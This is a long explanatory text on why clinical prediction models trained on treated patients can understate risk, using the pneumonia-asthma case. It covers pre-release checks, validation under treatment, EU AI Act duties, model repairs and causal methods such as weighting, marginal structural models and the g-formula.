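
### What a careful review can miss

Large models have too many curves to read. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built has 4,456 terms, and at one minute each, a reviewer would need about 74 hours. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC drops without each one. But a dangerous error about a rare condition barely affects the AUC. Sorting by the most points a term can add or subtract for any patient would be more likely to put such an error near the top.

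Reviewers can also check the terms that matter for an individual patient, usually fewer than 100. Caruana and colleagues list the six terms that raise each example patient's risk the most. Errors like the asthma one lower the predicted risk, so a reviewer should start with the terms that lower it the most. The readmission model may contain such an error. It predicts a lower risk for people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year, many of whom are on dialysis and visit the hospital once or twice a week. These people are seriously ill, and the frequent care may keep them from being readmitted.

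The model can split one effect across correlated features. Because the algorithm adjusts each curve in turn by small steps, a reduction of 0.22 points for asthma could end up as 0.11 for asthma and 0.11 for inhalers. Each curve would then look almost flat, and a reviewer might dismiss both. To avoid this, the group can choose typical patients, such as someone with asthma, an inhaler and wheezing, and check the total of the related terms for each one.

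Errors that look plausible are even harder to catch. If intensive care prevented 28% of deaths in the first invented hospital, it would hide most but not all of the danger of asthma. Asthma would still raise the predicted risk, as every clinician would expect, so they would accept the curve. Asking clinicians how large they expect each effect to be may help, but their expectations also come from treated patients. A doctor whose asthmatic patients have always gone straight to intensive care may never have seen how they do without it.

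Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true finding because it looks odd. For example, the better outcomes of asthmatic patients in the British influenza cohort may have been real. A reviewer who assumed that every protective effect of asthma was an error would be relying on a guess instead of the evidence.

Many hospitals also use models that have no curves to read. These hospitals could fit a GAM to the same records and review its curves instead. Lengerich and colleagues found that the misleading effects of chronic illness in the pneumonia data appeared regardless of the type of model, so the other model has probably learned the patterns that the GAM reveals, but the hospital would have to test that model to find out.

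## Testing data and model before release

A data team can also test the records and predictions directly, even if the model has no curves to read. The six checks below are a proposal. Each can miss some problems, so a model that passes one may still be unsafe.

### Draw the path from arrival to outcome

The team needs a list of features with the time at which each value was recorded, and someone who knows how patients move through the department. Together they draw the path:

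arrival → first measurements → triage decision → tests and treatment → outcome

Developers can record when each feature's value becomes available, remove the features that come after the triage decision, and retrain the model. A large fall in AUC means much of the earlier accuracy came from information a triage nurse wouldn't have. In the pneumonia project's first dataset, this check would have flagged the worst readings from the first 48 hours.

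Leaks can also come from how researchers prepare the records. Lasko and colleagues describe a common one in sepsis data, where researchers include records only up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but include the whole stay for everyone else. Events near discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then reveal that a patient never had sepsis. Even a patient's ID number can leak the outcome if researchers took mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy patients from another, then numbered them in order.

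The team should check the patient inclusion rules in the same way. Van Geloven and colleagues warn against keeping only people who never started a treatment during follow-up, because this can cause *immortal time bias*. Someone who dies an hour after arrival has had little time to start treatment, so the untreated group includes a disproportionate share of early deaths, which makes going without treatment look more dangerous than it is.

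This check does not catch the asthma error, because patients have asthma before they arrive. It also depends on accurate timestamps, but staff may enter a reading hours after taking it.

### Compare the care that patients received

The next check needs treatment records, even if the model doesn't use them. The team lists every feature that lowers predicted risk. If the model has no curves, the team can find these features by changing one entry at a time in the test records, for example from "no asthma" to "asthma", and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. The team then compares how often patients with and without each feature went to intensive care or received early treatment. In the first invented hospital, 80% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others went to intensive care, which is a clear warning that asthma may look safe because of the treatment these patients received.

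The team can also work out whether the difference in care is large enough to matter. Let R be the recorded risk of patients with the feature divided by that of patients without it, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the two groups who were treated. If the groups were in equal danger without treatment, the proportion of deaths that treatment must prevent to produce R is:

e = (1 − R)/(p₁ − Rp₀)

Asthma appeared to lower risk by about a fifth, so R is 0.8 and e is 0.2/0.72, or 28%. This matches the central estimate from the Medicare study of intensive care, so treatment could plausibly explain the pattern if asthma added no danger. If asthma did add danger, treatment would have to prevent more deaths than that. But if only 12% of asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care, e would be 500%, which is impossible, and the team would have to look for another cause.

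The table includes only recorded care. The pneumonia project's 46 features included no treatments, so the team would have needed other data to build the table. Treatment can also make a condition look less dangerous than it is without making it look safe. The check misses such a condition unless the team also tabulates care for features that raise predicted risk.

### Add intensive care to the outcome

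The team can refit the model with the same features to predict death *or* admission to intensive care, then list the features whose effect changes sign. In the invented hospital, the weight for asthma in a logistic regression would go from −0.24 to +2.99. A change like that suggests doctors worry about these patients and treat them accordingly.

A change in the sign of asthma's weight after refitting the model doesn't show that doctors are right to consider asthma dangerous. The sign would change in the same way if asthma added no danger but doctors still sent 80% of asthmatic patients to intensive care. The refitted model is therefore only a test, and a hospital shouldn't use it for triage.

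The outcome has to include precautionary admissions because the team is trying to detect them, although Cooper and colleagues sensibly left them out of their "dire outcome" in 2005. The check misses extra care on an ordinary ward, such as faster antibiotics, and it can miss selection in who is admitted to hospital. If doctors admit asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, and only severity determines who goes to intensive care, asthma will look protective with either outcome.

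### Predict from process data alone

The team trains a second model only on *process data*, which describe what staff did and when but contain no results or vital signs. These data include the hour and weekday of each test, the time since the previous one, the number of tests, and which department or doctor ordered them. If this model's AUC is close to the full model's, the full model may add little to what doctors' behaviour already reveals.

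The list should include things that seem irrelevant. Lasko and colleagues point out that a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of which machine took an X-ray or which physician ordered a test. In the pneumonia X-ray study, the hospital alone accounted for much of the network's AUC.

As with the models built from hospital charges, a high score may only reflect that sicker patients get more care. To check whether the full model relies on process data, the team can retrain it without those data and measure how much its AUC falls. A low score doesn't rule out the asthma effect, because a history of asthma isn't process data.

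### Leave one hospital out

If the records come from several hospitals, the team can train the model on all but one and test it on the remaining one, then repeat this for each hospital. For every suspicious feature, the team compares the errors with local treatment rates.

The table does this for four invented hospitals with equal numbers of asthmatic patients. As before, these patients have a 16% risk of death on the ward, and intensive care prevents 60% of deaths.

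| Asthmatic patients sent to intensive care | Death rate predicted from the other three hospitals | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| 60% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| 80% | 12.2% | 8.3% |

The model predicts too few deaths at hospitals where asthmatic patients seldom go to intensive care and too many where they usually do. This pattern is the sign that treatment is masking the risk. The actual death rates lie on a straight line, falling by 1.92 percentage points for every extra 20% of patients treated in intensive care. Extending the line to the point where no patients are gives a death rate of 16%, the risk on the ward. Death rates from real hospitals won't fit a line this closely, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and how well their treatments work. A data team may also have records from only a few hospitals.

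Comparing hospitals would show no pattern if they all treat asthma alike. Developers might also use the comparison to keep only features whose effects are the same everywhere. Lasko and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy, perhaps by a lot if unstable patterns are as common in clinical data as they suspect.

### Ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be

The last check concerns causes that nobody measured, such as how ill patients looked on arrival. One common measure is the *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the feature and the outcome to explain the association completely. For a feature that lowers risk, the team first turns the risk ratio upside down, so that 0.8 becomes 1.25, and then calculates:

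E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the pneumonia model that Lengerich and colleagues fitted, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. If we treat that as a risk ratio of 0.8, which is roughly right when one patient in ten dies, the E-value is 1.8. This means that a hidden cause could account for the whole effect if it multiplied the risk of death by 1.8 and was 1.8 times as common in patients without asthma. Severe illness that the 46 features failed to capture could easily be that strong.

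A hidden cause must be stronger to hide a real danger. If asthma actually multiplied the risk of death by 1.45, as on the invented ward, the hidden cause would need a risk ratio of about 3 with both asthma and death.

A low E-value is a reason not to interpret the effect as a benefit of asthma, but it doesn't show that a hidden cause exists. A high E-value doesn't make the model safe either, because asthma may actually improve survival by leading to better care. In that case no hidden cause is involved, and the team needs the comparison of treatment rates instead.

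### Can software find shortcuts automatically?

Software can speed up some of this work, such as changing entries one at a time or searching curves for sudden jumps. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained medical image models to predict a personal characteristic, such as age, alongside the disease, and varied how strongly each model encoded that characteristic. If a model becomes less fair between groups as the encoding gets stronger, it is probably using the characteristic as a shortcut. They also found unfairness that a shortcut did not explain.

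This method requires someone to name the characteristic first, and it judges predictions against recorded outcomes. It is poorly suited to the asthma problem, because a model that wrongly treats asthma as lowering risk still matches the recorded deaths among patients with and without asthma.

### Why accuracy on treated patients misleads

Validation, which tests a model on new patients, has the same weakness. Suppose a team builds a model that correctly predicts the risk of death without intensive care, then tests it on the invented hospital's records. For 1,000 asthmatic patients, the model predicts 160 deaths, but only 83 occur. The model seems to overestimate risk by almost a factor of two, and the team may well replace it with one that predicts an 8.3% risk.

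Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, used simulations to measure this effect. They built models on 1,000 simulated untreated patients and tested them on another 1,000, many of whom were treated. In the standard scenario, 20% of patients would have had the outcome without treatment. Half of the test patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to get it. The researchers ran each of 15 scenarios 10,000 times.

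They also tried two corrections. One leaves out the treated patients. The other, *inverse probability weighting*, also leaves them out but gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble them. If 80% of patients like a given untreated patient were treated, that untreated patient counts five times.

The table gives the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, which should be 1, and the AUC.

| Scenario | True value without treatment | Treatment ignored | Treated patients left out | Left out, with weighting |
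|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00; AUC 0.67 | 0.76; AUC 0.63 | 1.01; AUC 0.65 | 1.00; AUC 0.66 |
| Treatment given at random | 1.00; AUC 0.67 | 0.79; AUC 0.66 | 1.00; AUC 0.67 | 1.00; AUC 0.67 |
| Treatment works better at high risk | 1.01; AUC 0.67 | 0.69; AUC 0.59 | 1.00; AUC 0.65 | 1.00; AUC 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above an 18% risk treated | 1.00; AUC 0.67 | 0.72; AUC 0.59 | 1.01; AUC 0.60 | 0.98; AUC 0.57 |
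| Strong hidden cause of treatment and outcome | 1.00; AUC 0.62 | 0.76; AUC 0.61 | 0.39; AUC 0.57 | 0.38; AUC 0.57 |

Ignoring treatment made a sound model look worse in every scenario. With three quarters of patients on a very effective treatment, the ratio fell to 0.49. Weighting corrected most of the error when doctors' decisions depended only on measured features and some patients at every level of risk went untreated. When nearly everyone above a risk threshold was treated, too few untreated patients were left to represent the treated ones, and the AUC estimates varied widely between repetitions.

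When there was a strong hidden cause, both corrections gave much worse results than no correction. The invented hospital shows why. There, 32 of the 200 asthmatic patients on the ward died. Counting each patient five times gives 160 deaths per 1,000, which is correct because doctors ignored severity when choosing whom to keep on the ward. If they had kept only the mildest fifth, whose risk was 8%, the same calculation would give 80, half the true figure.

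The simulations are simpler than hospital data, with two measured features, a single treatment and a model built entirely on untreated patients. Their results apply only to models meant to predict risk without treatment. Pajouheshnia and colleagues note that the team has no reason to remove a treatment's effect if the treatment is part of usual care wherever the hospital will use the model. But they were alarmed that an earlier review of cardiovascular models found very few validation studies that reported which treatments patients received during follow-up.

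### Silent running

Many of these checks use old records, but *silent running*, also called shadow mode, uses live data. The hospital connects the model to its live systems and records its predictions without showing them to the staff treating patients. This can reveal practical faults, such as a blood result that arrives after the model needs it, a heart rate in the wrong field, or a model that flags far more patients as high-risk than the department can handle. It also shows whether the model still predicts well on current patients.

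A silent run can't reveal harm from changed care, because no care changes. Asthmatic patients at the invented hospital still go to intensive care, and they die about as often as the model predicts. Even a long, successful silent run confirms only that the model estimates risk accurately under current care. The results would be just as good if the hospital planned to use the model to send those patients home.

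The hospital can learn more from silent running by recording what the model would have recommended. It can then count how many of the admitted patients whom the model would have sent home needed oxygen, intravenous drugs or intensive care. If 80% of the asthmatic patients in this group went to intensive care, their low death rate is no evidence that they would have been safe at home. The pneumonia project's 2005 study had 132 admitted patients whom the model would have sent home. Reviewing their treatment would have tested the assumption that they would have done equally well as outpatients, though it couldn't have proved it.

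### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial can measure how using the model affects patients, because it changes care in one group and not in another. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole hospitals to use the model or continue usual care, then comparing patients' outcomes. Randomising patients within a hospital makes it harder to keep the two groups' care separate, because a doctor who has learned from the model's scores may treat the comparison patients differently too.

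The average result can hide an error that affects a small group. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, the model changes nothing for the others, and the risk of death for asthmatic patients sent home is 25%, as in the earlier example. The table shows roughly how many patients each trial arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the usual 5% significance level.

| Asthmatic patients sent home | Deaths among asthmatic patients (usual care / model) | Patients per arm, comparing all deaths | Patients per arm, comparing only asthmatic patients |
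|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% / 25% | 5,500 | 740 |
| One in ten | 8.3% / 10.0% | 520,000 | 47,000 |

These figures are for randomising individual patients. Randomising hospitals requires more patients, because those at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If doctors overrule the model most of the time, even a large trial could miss the harm. More asthmatic patients might also die while the overall death rate falls, if the model helps other patients enough. Researchers should therefore use the earlier checks to decide which groups to analyse separately, and name those groups before the trial starts.

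A trial also exposes patients to the error it is meant to detect. At a death rate of 25% against 8.3%, the researchers would need to stop the trial quickly, so a trial is no substitute for checking the model beforehand. The trial should include the kinds of patients the model will later be used on, which trials often fail to do. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 94% of adults with asthma would have been ineligible for the trials that defined asthma treatment.

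Even a good trial tests a model together with the doctors who use it. If they overrule the model for asthmatic patients during the trial but later come to trust it, the trial's result may no longer hold.

### What checklists and the law require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers about prediction models. Its items include the model's purpose, its place in patients' care, any treatments patients received, and how the analysis dealt with those treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues object that reporting guidelines don't prompt researchers to explain exactly how a prediction should support a treatment decision. They suggest that researchers also describe the predicted risk in a way that distinguishes treatment patients were already taking from treatment started at the time of the prediction or later. Researchers writing about the pneumonia model would then have to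 state whether "low risk" meant low risk in hospital or at home.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who judge a model, such as reviewers or a hospital thinking of buying one. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, covering patients and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Users also judge whether the study applies to their own question. This matters most for triage, because a model that accurately predicts risk under current care could do well on the other questions and still be wrong for deciding whom to send home.

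These checklists are guidance, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties and classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a non-binding draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026, give examples. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), these include a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment, but not tools for managing appointments. Having a clinician review the output doesn't exempt a system, and a triage tool that is also a medical device has to meet both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

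The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets the current dates.

| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
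| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A triage tool that is also a medical device falls under the first two rows, so it presumably has to comply from the earlier date. How a publicly run hospital is organised may determine whether the last row covers it.

The duties include data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration. Developers must also check their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. An asthma effect that could lead hospitals to send home patients who then die seems to be such a bias, but a developer who checked only for unequal accuracy between groups would not find it.

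## Repairing the model or predicting risk under a stated treatment

A team that finds an asthma-type error can edit the model so that asthma no longer lowers predicted risk, or build a new model that predicts what would happen under the care that doctors are considering. Editing can take minutes, but the rest of the model still predicts risk under current care. A new model needs better data and depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

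### Five ways to remove the asthma effect

Caruana and colleagues name five repairs. In a readable model, developers can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. With any model, including a neural network, they can remove the asthma feature and retrain, leave asthmatic patients out of the training data, or relabel every asthmatic patient in that data as having died.

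The table shows each repair applied to the first invented hospital, where one patient in ten has asthma. A correct prediction for the average asthmatic patient would be 16% on the ward, or 25% at home.

| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 10.1% |
| Reverse the asthma term, from −0.22 to +0.22 | 12.3% |
| Remove asthma and retrain | 10.1%, or as low as 8.3% if other features reveal asthma |
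| Leave out asthmatic patients | 10.3% |
| Relabel asthmatic patients as deaths | Almost 100% |

Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthmatic patients the hospital's average risk. If the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will now admit the average asthmatic patient but still send home one who is slightly younger or healthier.

Whoever redraws the term has to choose its new value, which would need to be about +0.5 to predict risk on the ward and +1.1 to predict risk at home. The model's curves don't show either value, so clinicians have to use their judgement, and most of their experience is with treated patients.

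Removing the asthma feature fails if records of inhalers or clinic visits identify the same patients. Leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data avoids that problem, because the data no longer include the group whose care lowered its death rate. But the model then scores a new asthmatic patient as someone without asthma, and it has no data on whether wheezing or low blood oxygen means something different in asthma. This repair makes most sense if the hospital also leaves decisions about asthmatic patients to doctors instead of the model.

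Relabelling asthmatic patients as deaths would get nearly all of them admitted, but the prediction would no longer be a probability of dying. Caruana and colleagues note that this relabelling conflates care with death. The model could also assign some of the added risk to features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing.

GAM Changer, a later tool from a group that includes Caruana, lets users reshape a model's curves on screen and see how the predictions change. This makes edits quicker and easier to review, but someone still has to decide what the curves should look like.

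### Does an edited model answer the right question?

Lasko and colleagues object that the edited model still predicts survival in hospital but is used to judge survival at home. The original researchers had assumed the two would be similar for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues add that later writers who cited only the 2015 paper missed this assumption and blamed machine learning for overlooking vital context.

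Editing one term leaves every other term describing risk in hospital. Suppose an expert somehow knows that asthmatic patients would have a 25% risk at home and edits the asthma term so that the model predicts this figure. Another patient has low blood oxygen but no asthma. The model predicts a 12% risk for this patient because oxygen therapy works well in hospital, although the risk at home would be 40%. The edited model ranks the asthmatic patient higher because it compares that patient's risk at home with the other patient's risk in hospital.

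Caruana and colleagues have a practical defence for repairing the model. Changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical, so developers have to learn from the records they have. Clinicians can also see an edit to a readable model, discuss it and reverse it. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues don't claim that the model's terms show cause and effect, and they describe adding causal analysis as very useful but difficult.

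Editing the model is a reasonable stopgap for a known error, since raising the predicted risk for asthma makes a dangerous discharge less likely. But Lasko and colleagues are right that the edited model still doesn't predict a patient's risk at home. A hospital deciding whom to discharge needs a model that does.

### Choosing which risk to predict

Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) define four risks that a model can predict when some patients start a treatment after the prediction. Let T be the time until death, V the time until treatment starts, h the end of the prediction period and X the patient's features.

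They illustrate the four definitions with 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The dialysis column gives ten-year risks for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, with a transplant as the treatment. The last column applies the same definitions to an asthmatic patient in the invented hospital, with intensive care as the treatment.

| Risk | Formula | Dialysis patient | Asthmatic patient |
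|---|---|---|---|
| Death under current care | P(T ≤ h given X) | 43% | 8.3% |
| Death or treatment, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ h given X) | 95% | 83.2% |
| Death before any treatment | P(T ≤ h and T < V given X) | 34% | 3.2% |
| Death if nobody received the treatment | P(T without treatment ≤ h given X) | 59–62% | 16% |

The range in the last row comes from four ways of estimating the same risk. Van Geloven and colleagues intended the model only as an illustration and did not report the uncertainty around its predictions.

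Only the risk without treatment can inform a decision about starting the treatment. The other three apply only if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the data. The 3.2% is especially misleading because it is low only when most asthmatic patients move to intensive care before they can die on the ward.

"Without treatment" also needs a precise meaning. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a patient's risk if they go untreated now but may start treatment later from their risk if they never start. A patient sent home with pneumonia can come back if they get worse, so a triage model should probably predict the risk of going home with antibiotics and the option to return. That risk could be much lower than the risk of staying at home whatever happens.

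Developers don't have to specify every treatment this way. In *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017) separate *guided* treatments, which the model will help doctors choose, from *background* treatments, which will continue as usual. If a model only helps allocate intensive care beds, ward antibiotics are a background treatment. If it helps decide who goes home, they no longer count as background, because a patient at home can't receive the same care.

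A hospital that wants to use its intensive care beds to save the most lives has to predict patients' risk of death both with and without intensive care. In the invented hospital, intensive care lowers that risk from 16% to 6.4% for asthmatic patients and from 11% to 4.4% for the others, so it prevents 9.6 deaths per 100 asthmatic patients and 6.6 per 100 others.

### Adding intensive care as a feature

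If developers add intensive care to the model as an ordinary feature and enter "no" for every new patient, the model predicts the outcome of patients who did not go to intensive care. Those patients may have stayed on the ward because they were less ill.

Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) explain when such a prediction would be valid. The model's other features must account for all common causes of treatment and outcome, and no feature may be a consequence of the treatment. The way patients entered the data must also not have created a false association. Developers usually choose features to improve accuracy, so a model is unlikely to meet these conditions by accident.

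In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues used records of 22,251 people in Dutch hospitals with COVID-19 and added a feature that switched on when a patient entered intensive care. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the predicted 28-day risk of death was 40% under current care and 39% with the feature switched off. Taken literally, these figures imply that closing every intensive care unit would have slightly improved his chance of survival. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the result mostly to missing information about severity, including breathing rate and blood oxygen.

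Building the model only on untreated patients has the same weakness, and building it only on treated patients is no better if the model will be used to decide whether to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Some people suggested using it to decide whether to operate, but its data included only patients who had surgery.

### How weighting recovers the missing risk

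Developers can use inverse probability weighting to build a model as well as to validate one. A patient who had a 20% chance of receiving the treatment they got is counted five times (1/0.2), to represent themselves and four similar patients who received different care.

In another invented example, half of 10,000 asthmatic patients arrive with low blood oxygen. Doctors send 80% of them to intensive care, but only 20% of the patients with normal oxygen. The risk of death on the ward is 24% with low oxygen and 8% with normal oxygen. Intensive care again prevents 60% of deaths.

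| Oxygen and place of care | Patients | Deaths | Chance of that care | Each patient counts | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, ward | 1,000 | 240 | 20% | 5 times | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Normal, ward | 4,000 | 320 | 80% | 1.25 times | 5,000 | 400 |
| Low, intensive care | 4,000 | 384 | 80% | 1.25 times | 5,000 | 480 |
| Normal, intensive care | 1,000 | 32 | 20% | 5 times | 5,000 | 160 |

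Before weighting, 11.2% of ward patients and 8.3% of intensive care patients died, so intensive care seems to prevent only about a quarter of deaths. Weighting gives both places the same mix of patients, and the death rates become 16% on the ward and 6.4% in intensive care. These are the true risks if all patients went to the ward or all went to intensive care. A developer can also fit a prediction model to the weighted patients.

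The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the data include every important factor that affected both treatment and death. If nobody had recorded blood oxygen in this example, each patient would appear to have had a 50% chance of either kind of care, so everyone would count twice and the ward estimate would stay at 11.2%. The team can't tell from the records whether a factor is missing, so it has to ask the doctors what they based their treatment decisions on.

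The second is that some patients of every kind received the care in question, which statisticians call *positivity*. If doctors sent 99% of patients with low oxygen to intensive care, only 50 would remain on the ward, and each would count as 100 patients. One extra death among those 50 would raise the overall ward estimate by one percentage point. If doctors sent every patient with low oxygen to intensive care, the data would contain no such patients on the ward to weight.

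The third is *consistency*, which means the care in the records must match the care the model is supposed to describe. Outcomes for patients who went home with daily nurse visits provide little evidence about the risk of going home without them.

### Why inpatient records can't give the risk at home

Every patient in the pneumonia project's first dataset was in hospital, so each had a 0% chance of home treatment in those data. The weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. Neither more inpatient data nor a more powerful algorithm would help.

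To estimate the risk at home, a team needs records of everyone who came to the emergency department, including patients doctors sent home, and follow-up that records later deaths. The project's second dataset, which included outpatients, could in principle have supported separate predictions for the kinds of patients doctors treated both in the hospital and at home.

If doctors always admit patients with both asthma and low oxygen, even complete emergency records contain no information about how those patients would do if sent home. A statistical model can extrapolate from milder cases, but for triage it would be safer to give no prediction and continue to admit them.

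Random assignment solves the problem of hidden causes, and van Geloven and colleagues note that ordinary prediction methods are enough when the data come from a randomised trial. But trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patients. A trial of home care for pneumonia would have to leave out anyone whom doctors thought too ill to go home, so it would provide no data on how those patients would do there.

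### When treatment can start later

Many treatments begin weeks or years after the prediction, often because the patient's condition has changed. For instance, people who never start a statin may be those whose cholesterol stayed low. An analysis without later cholesterol measurements doesn't account for this. Adding them as predictors doesn't work either, because a patient's future cholesterol is unknown at the time of prediction and adjusting for it would hide some of the statin's benefit.

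A *marginal structural model* uses the later measurements only to calculate the weights. Sperrin and colleagues describe the steps:

1. For each period, estimate the chance that the patient would receive the treatment they actually received, given their starting features, earlier treatment and all measurements so far.
2. Estimate the same chance from the starting features and earlier treatment alone.
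3. Divide the second chance by the first, and multiply the results for all periods to get the patient's weight.
4. Fit a model to the weighted patients, using their starting features and their treatment in each period.
5. Predict the risk for a new patient with treatment set to "none" throughout.

Suppose a patient went untreated for a year. Based on their starting features, they had a 60% chance of going untreated, but their cholesterol then rose, which lowered the chance to 20%. The patient counts three times (0.6/0.2) because most similar patients whose cholesterol rose started treatment.

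Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two points in time. They asked how many patients each model would select for treatment if doctors treated everyone with an untreated risk above 40%. In one version of the simulation, the marginal structural model selected 29.2% of patients. A model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%, one built on patients untreated at the start selected 14.9%, and one that included starting treatment as a feature selected 15.1%. The method should work here because the simulation contained no hidden causes.

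In real data the difference was smaller. Sperrin and colleagues used the records of 2,974,812 people in England, 5.7% of whom started a statin during follow-up. At a treatment threshold of 10% ten-year risk, the marginal structural model selected 26.2% of people and the standard model 22.6%. The marginal structural model's predictions also matched the outcomes of people who never took statins more closely, but that check is weak because people who never start a statin differ from those who do. The model also estimated that statins lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%, less than trials have generally found, so some confounding by indication probably remained.

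### A treatment-free prediction for prostate cancer

The *g-formula* uses prediction instead of weighting. It estimates each kind of patient's risk under the stated treatment, then averages those risks over the whole group. In the oxygen example, it would apply the 24% ward risk to all 5,000 patients with low oxygen and the 8% risk to the other 5,000. That gives 1,600 deaths, or 16%, the same answer as weighting.

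In *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 709 men in Turin whose prostate cancer had not yet spread. About 43% had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. The researchers estimated each man's monthly chances of the cancer spreading and of dying from something else, and used these to simulate 7,090 men who never had the operation. They then refitted an existing prediction model to the simulated men and compared it with the version fitted to the real men.

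The two versions performed almost equally well on the simulated men, with five-year AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83. Refitting moved 11.6% of the real patients into a different risk band, and most of these bands were five percentage points wide. Small differences are unsurprising because only 48 men had cancer that spread, and the operation's estimated effect on spread was uncertain.

More worryingly, men who had the operation died of causes other than prostate cancer at a rate 61% lower than men who did not, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and deprivation. Removing the prostate is very unlikely to prevent that many deaths from heart disease or other cancers. Surgeons probably chose healthier men, as Zugna and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation nevertheless treated the difference as an effect of surgery, so it probably predicts too many deaths from other causes among men who do not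 have surgery.

### Checking predictions that nobody can observe

Treatment makes a correct prediction of untreated risk look too high in ordinary validation. Zugna and colleagues describe a newer approach that Keogh and van Geloven published in 2024. Researchers stop following each test patient when their care departs from the stated treatment, which is called *artificial censoring*. They then give more weight to remaining patients who resemble those censored, and compare the weighted outcomes with the predictions. Keogh and van Geloven showed that the method worked on simulated data and tried it on part of a real dataset, but they wanted more research on how to combine it with cross-validation.

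This kind of validation relies on the same assumptions as the model it tests. If neither dataset in the oxygen example recorded blood oxygen, the model would wrongly predict an 11.2% risk on the ward, and the weighted test data would give the same wrong figure.

Evidence from outside the records can expose such an error. Zugna and colleagues mention work that takes the effect of a treatment from clinical trials instead of estimating it from doctors' choices. In the first invented hospital, where severity doesn't affect who goes to intensive care, dividing the recorded risk of 8.3% by (1 − ep) reverses the masking formula. With e at 60% and p at 80%, this gives the ward risk of 16%. But the result depends heavily on e. With e at 28%, the figure from the Medicare study, it is only 10.7%.

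### How published models handle treatment

Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 articles on cardiovascular prediction models published up to June 2013. In 91 of them (30%), the researchers did not mention treatment, and in 79 (26%), they excluded treated people. Of the 155 articles that developed a model, 86 (55%) included treatment as a feature, almost always as it stood at the start of the study. Only three of the 302 reported changes in medication during follow-up.

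Such changes can be large. In one study that Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite, the share of participants taking statins rose from 9.7% to 63.7% over ten years. Reporting did improve. Among the articles from 2009 onwards, 83% gave some information about treatment, compared with 56% of earlier ones.

The COVID-19 models did worse on a stricter test, which asked whether the risk each model predicted suited its recommended use. Prosepe and colleagues applied this test to 33 papers published by 5 May 2020. The predicted risk clearly suited the recommended use in five papers (15%), all of which set out to predict a combination of death and treatment. Seven (21%) were unclear about which risk they predicted. The other 21 (64%) recommended their models for treatment decisions without an analysis that could support that use. Of those 21, twelve didn't mention treatments that patients received after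 the prediction, five mentioned them but didn't adjust for them, and four counted treatment as part of the outcome. None of the 33 papers estimated the risk without treatment.

The COVID-19 papers date from the first months of the pandemic, and the cardiovascular review covers articles only up to June 2013, so neither review shows how common the problem is now. But the asthma case was well known by 2020, and most of the COVID-19 models still repeated its central mistake.

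### When current care is the right target

Risk under current care is the right choice when the prediction won't change the care it assumes, as in bed planning. An insurer setting a budget needs the costs of care as doctors provide it. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest care planning and psychological support for patients as suitable uses. A dialysis patient who asks about the future probably cares more about the 43% risk, which allows for the chance of a transplant, than about the 59–62% risk in a world without transplants.

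Prosepe and colleagues add another use, selecting patients for trials of new treatments, because researchers often want people who remain at high risk despite the best available care. Comparing hospitals, the original purpose of the pneumonia data, is also a suitable use. If a model trained on the first invented hospital's data predicts 83 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients and the second hospital records 141, the gap is a reason to ask why the second hospital sends so few of them to intensive care. Editing the model's asthma term would hide much of that gap.
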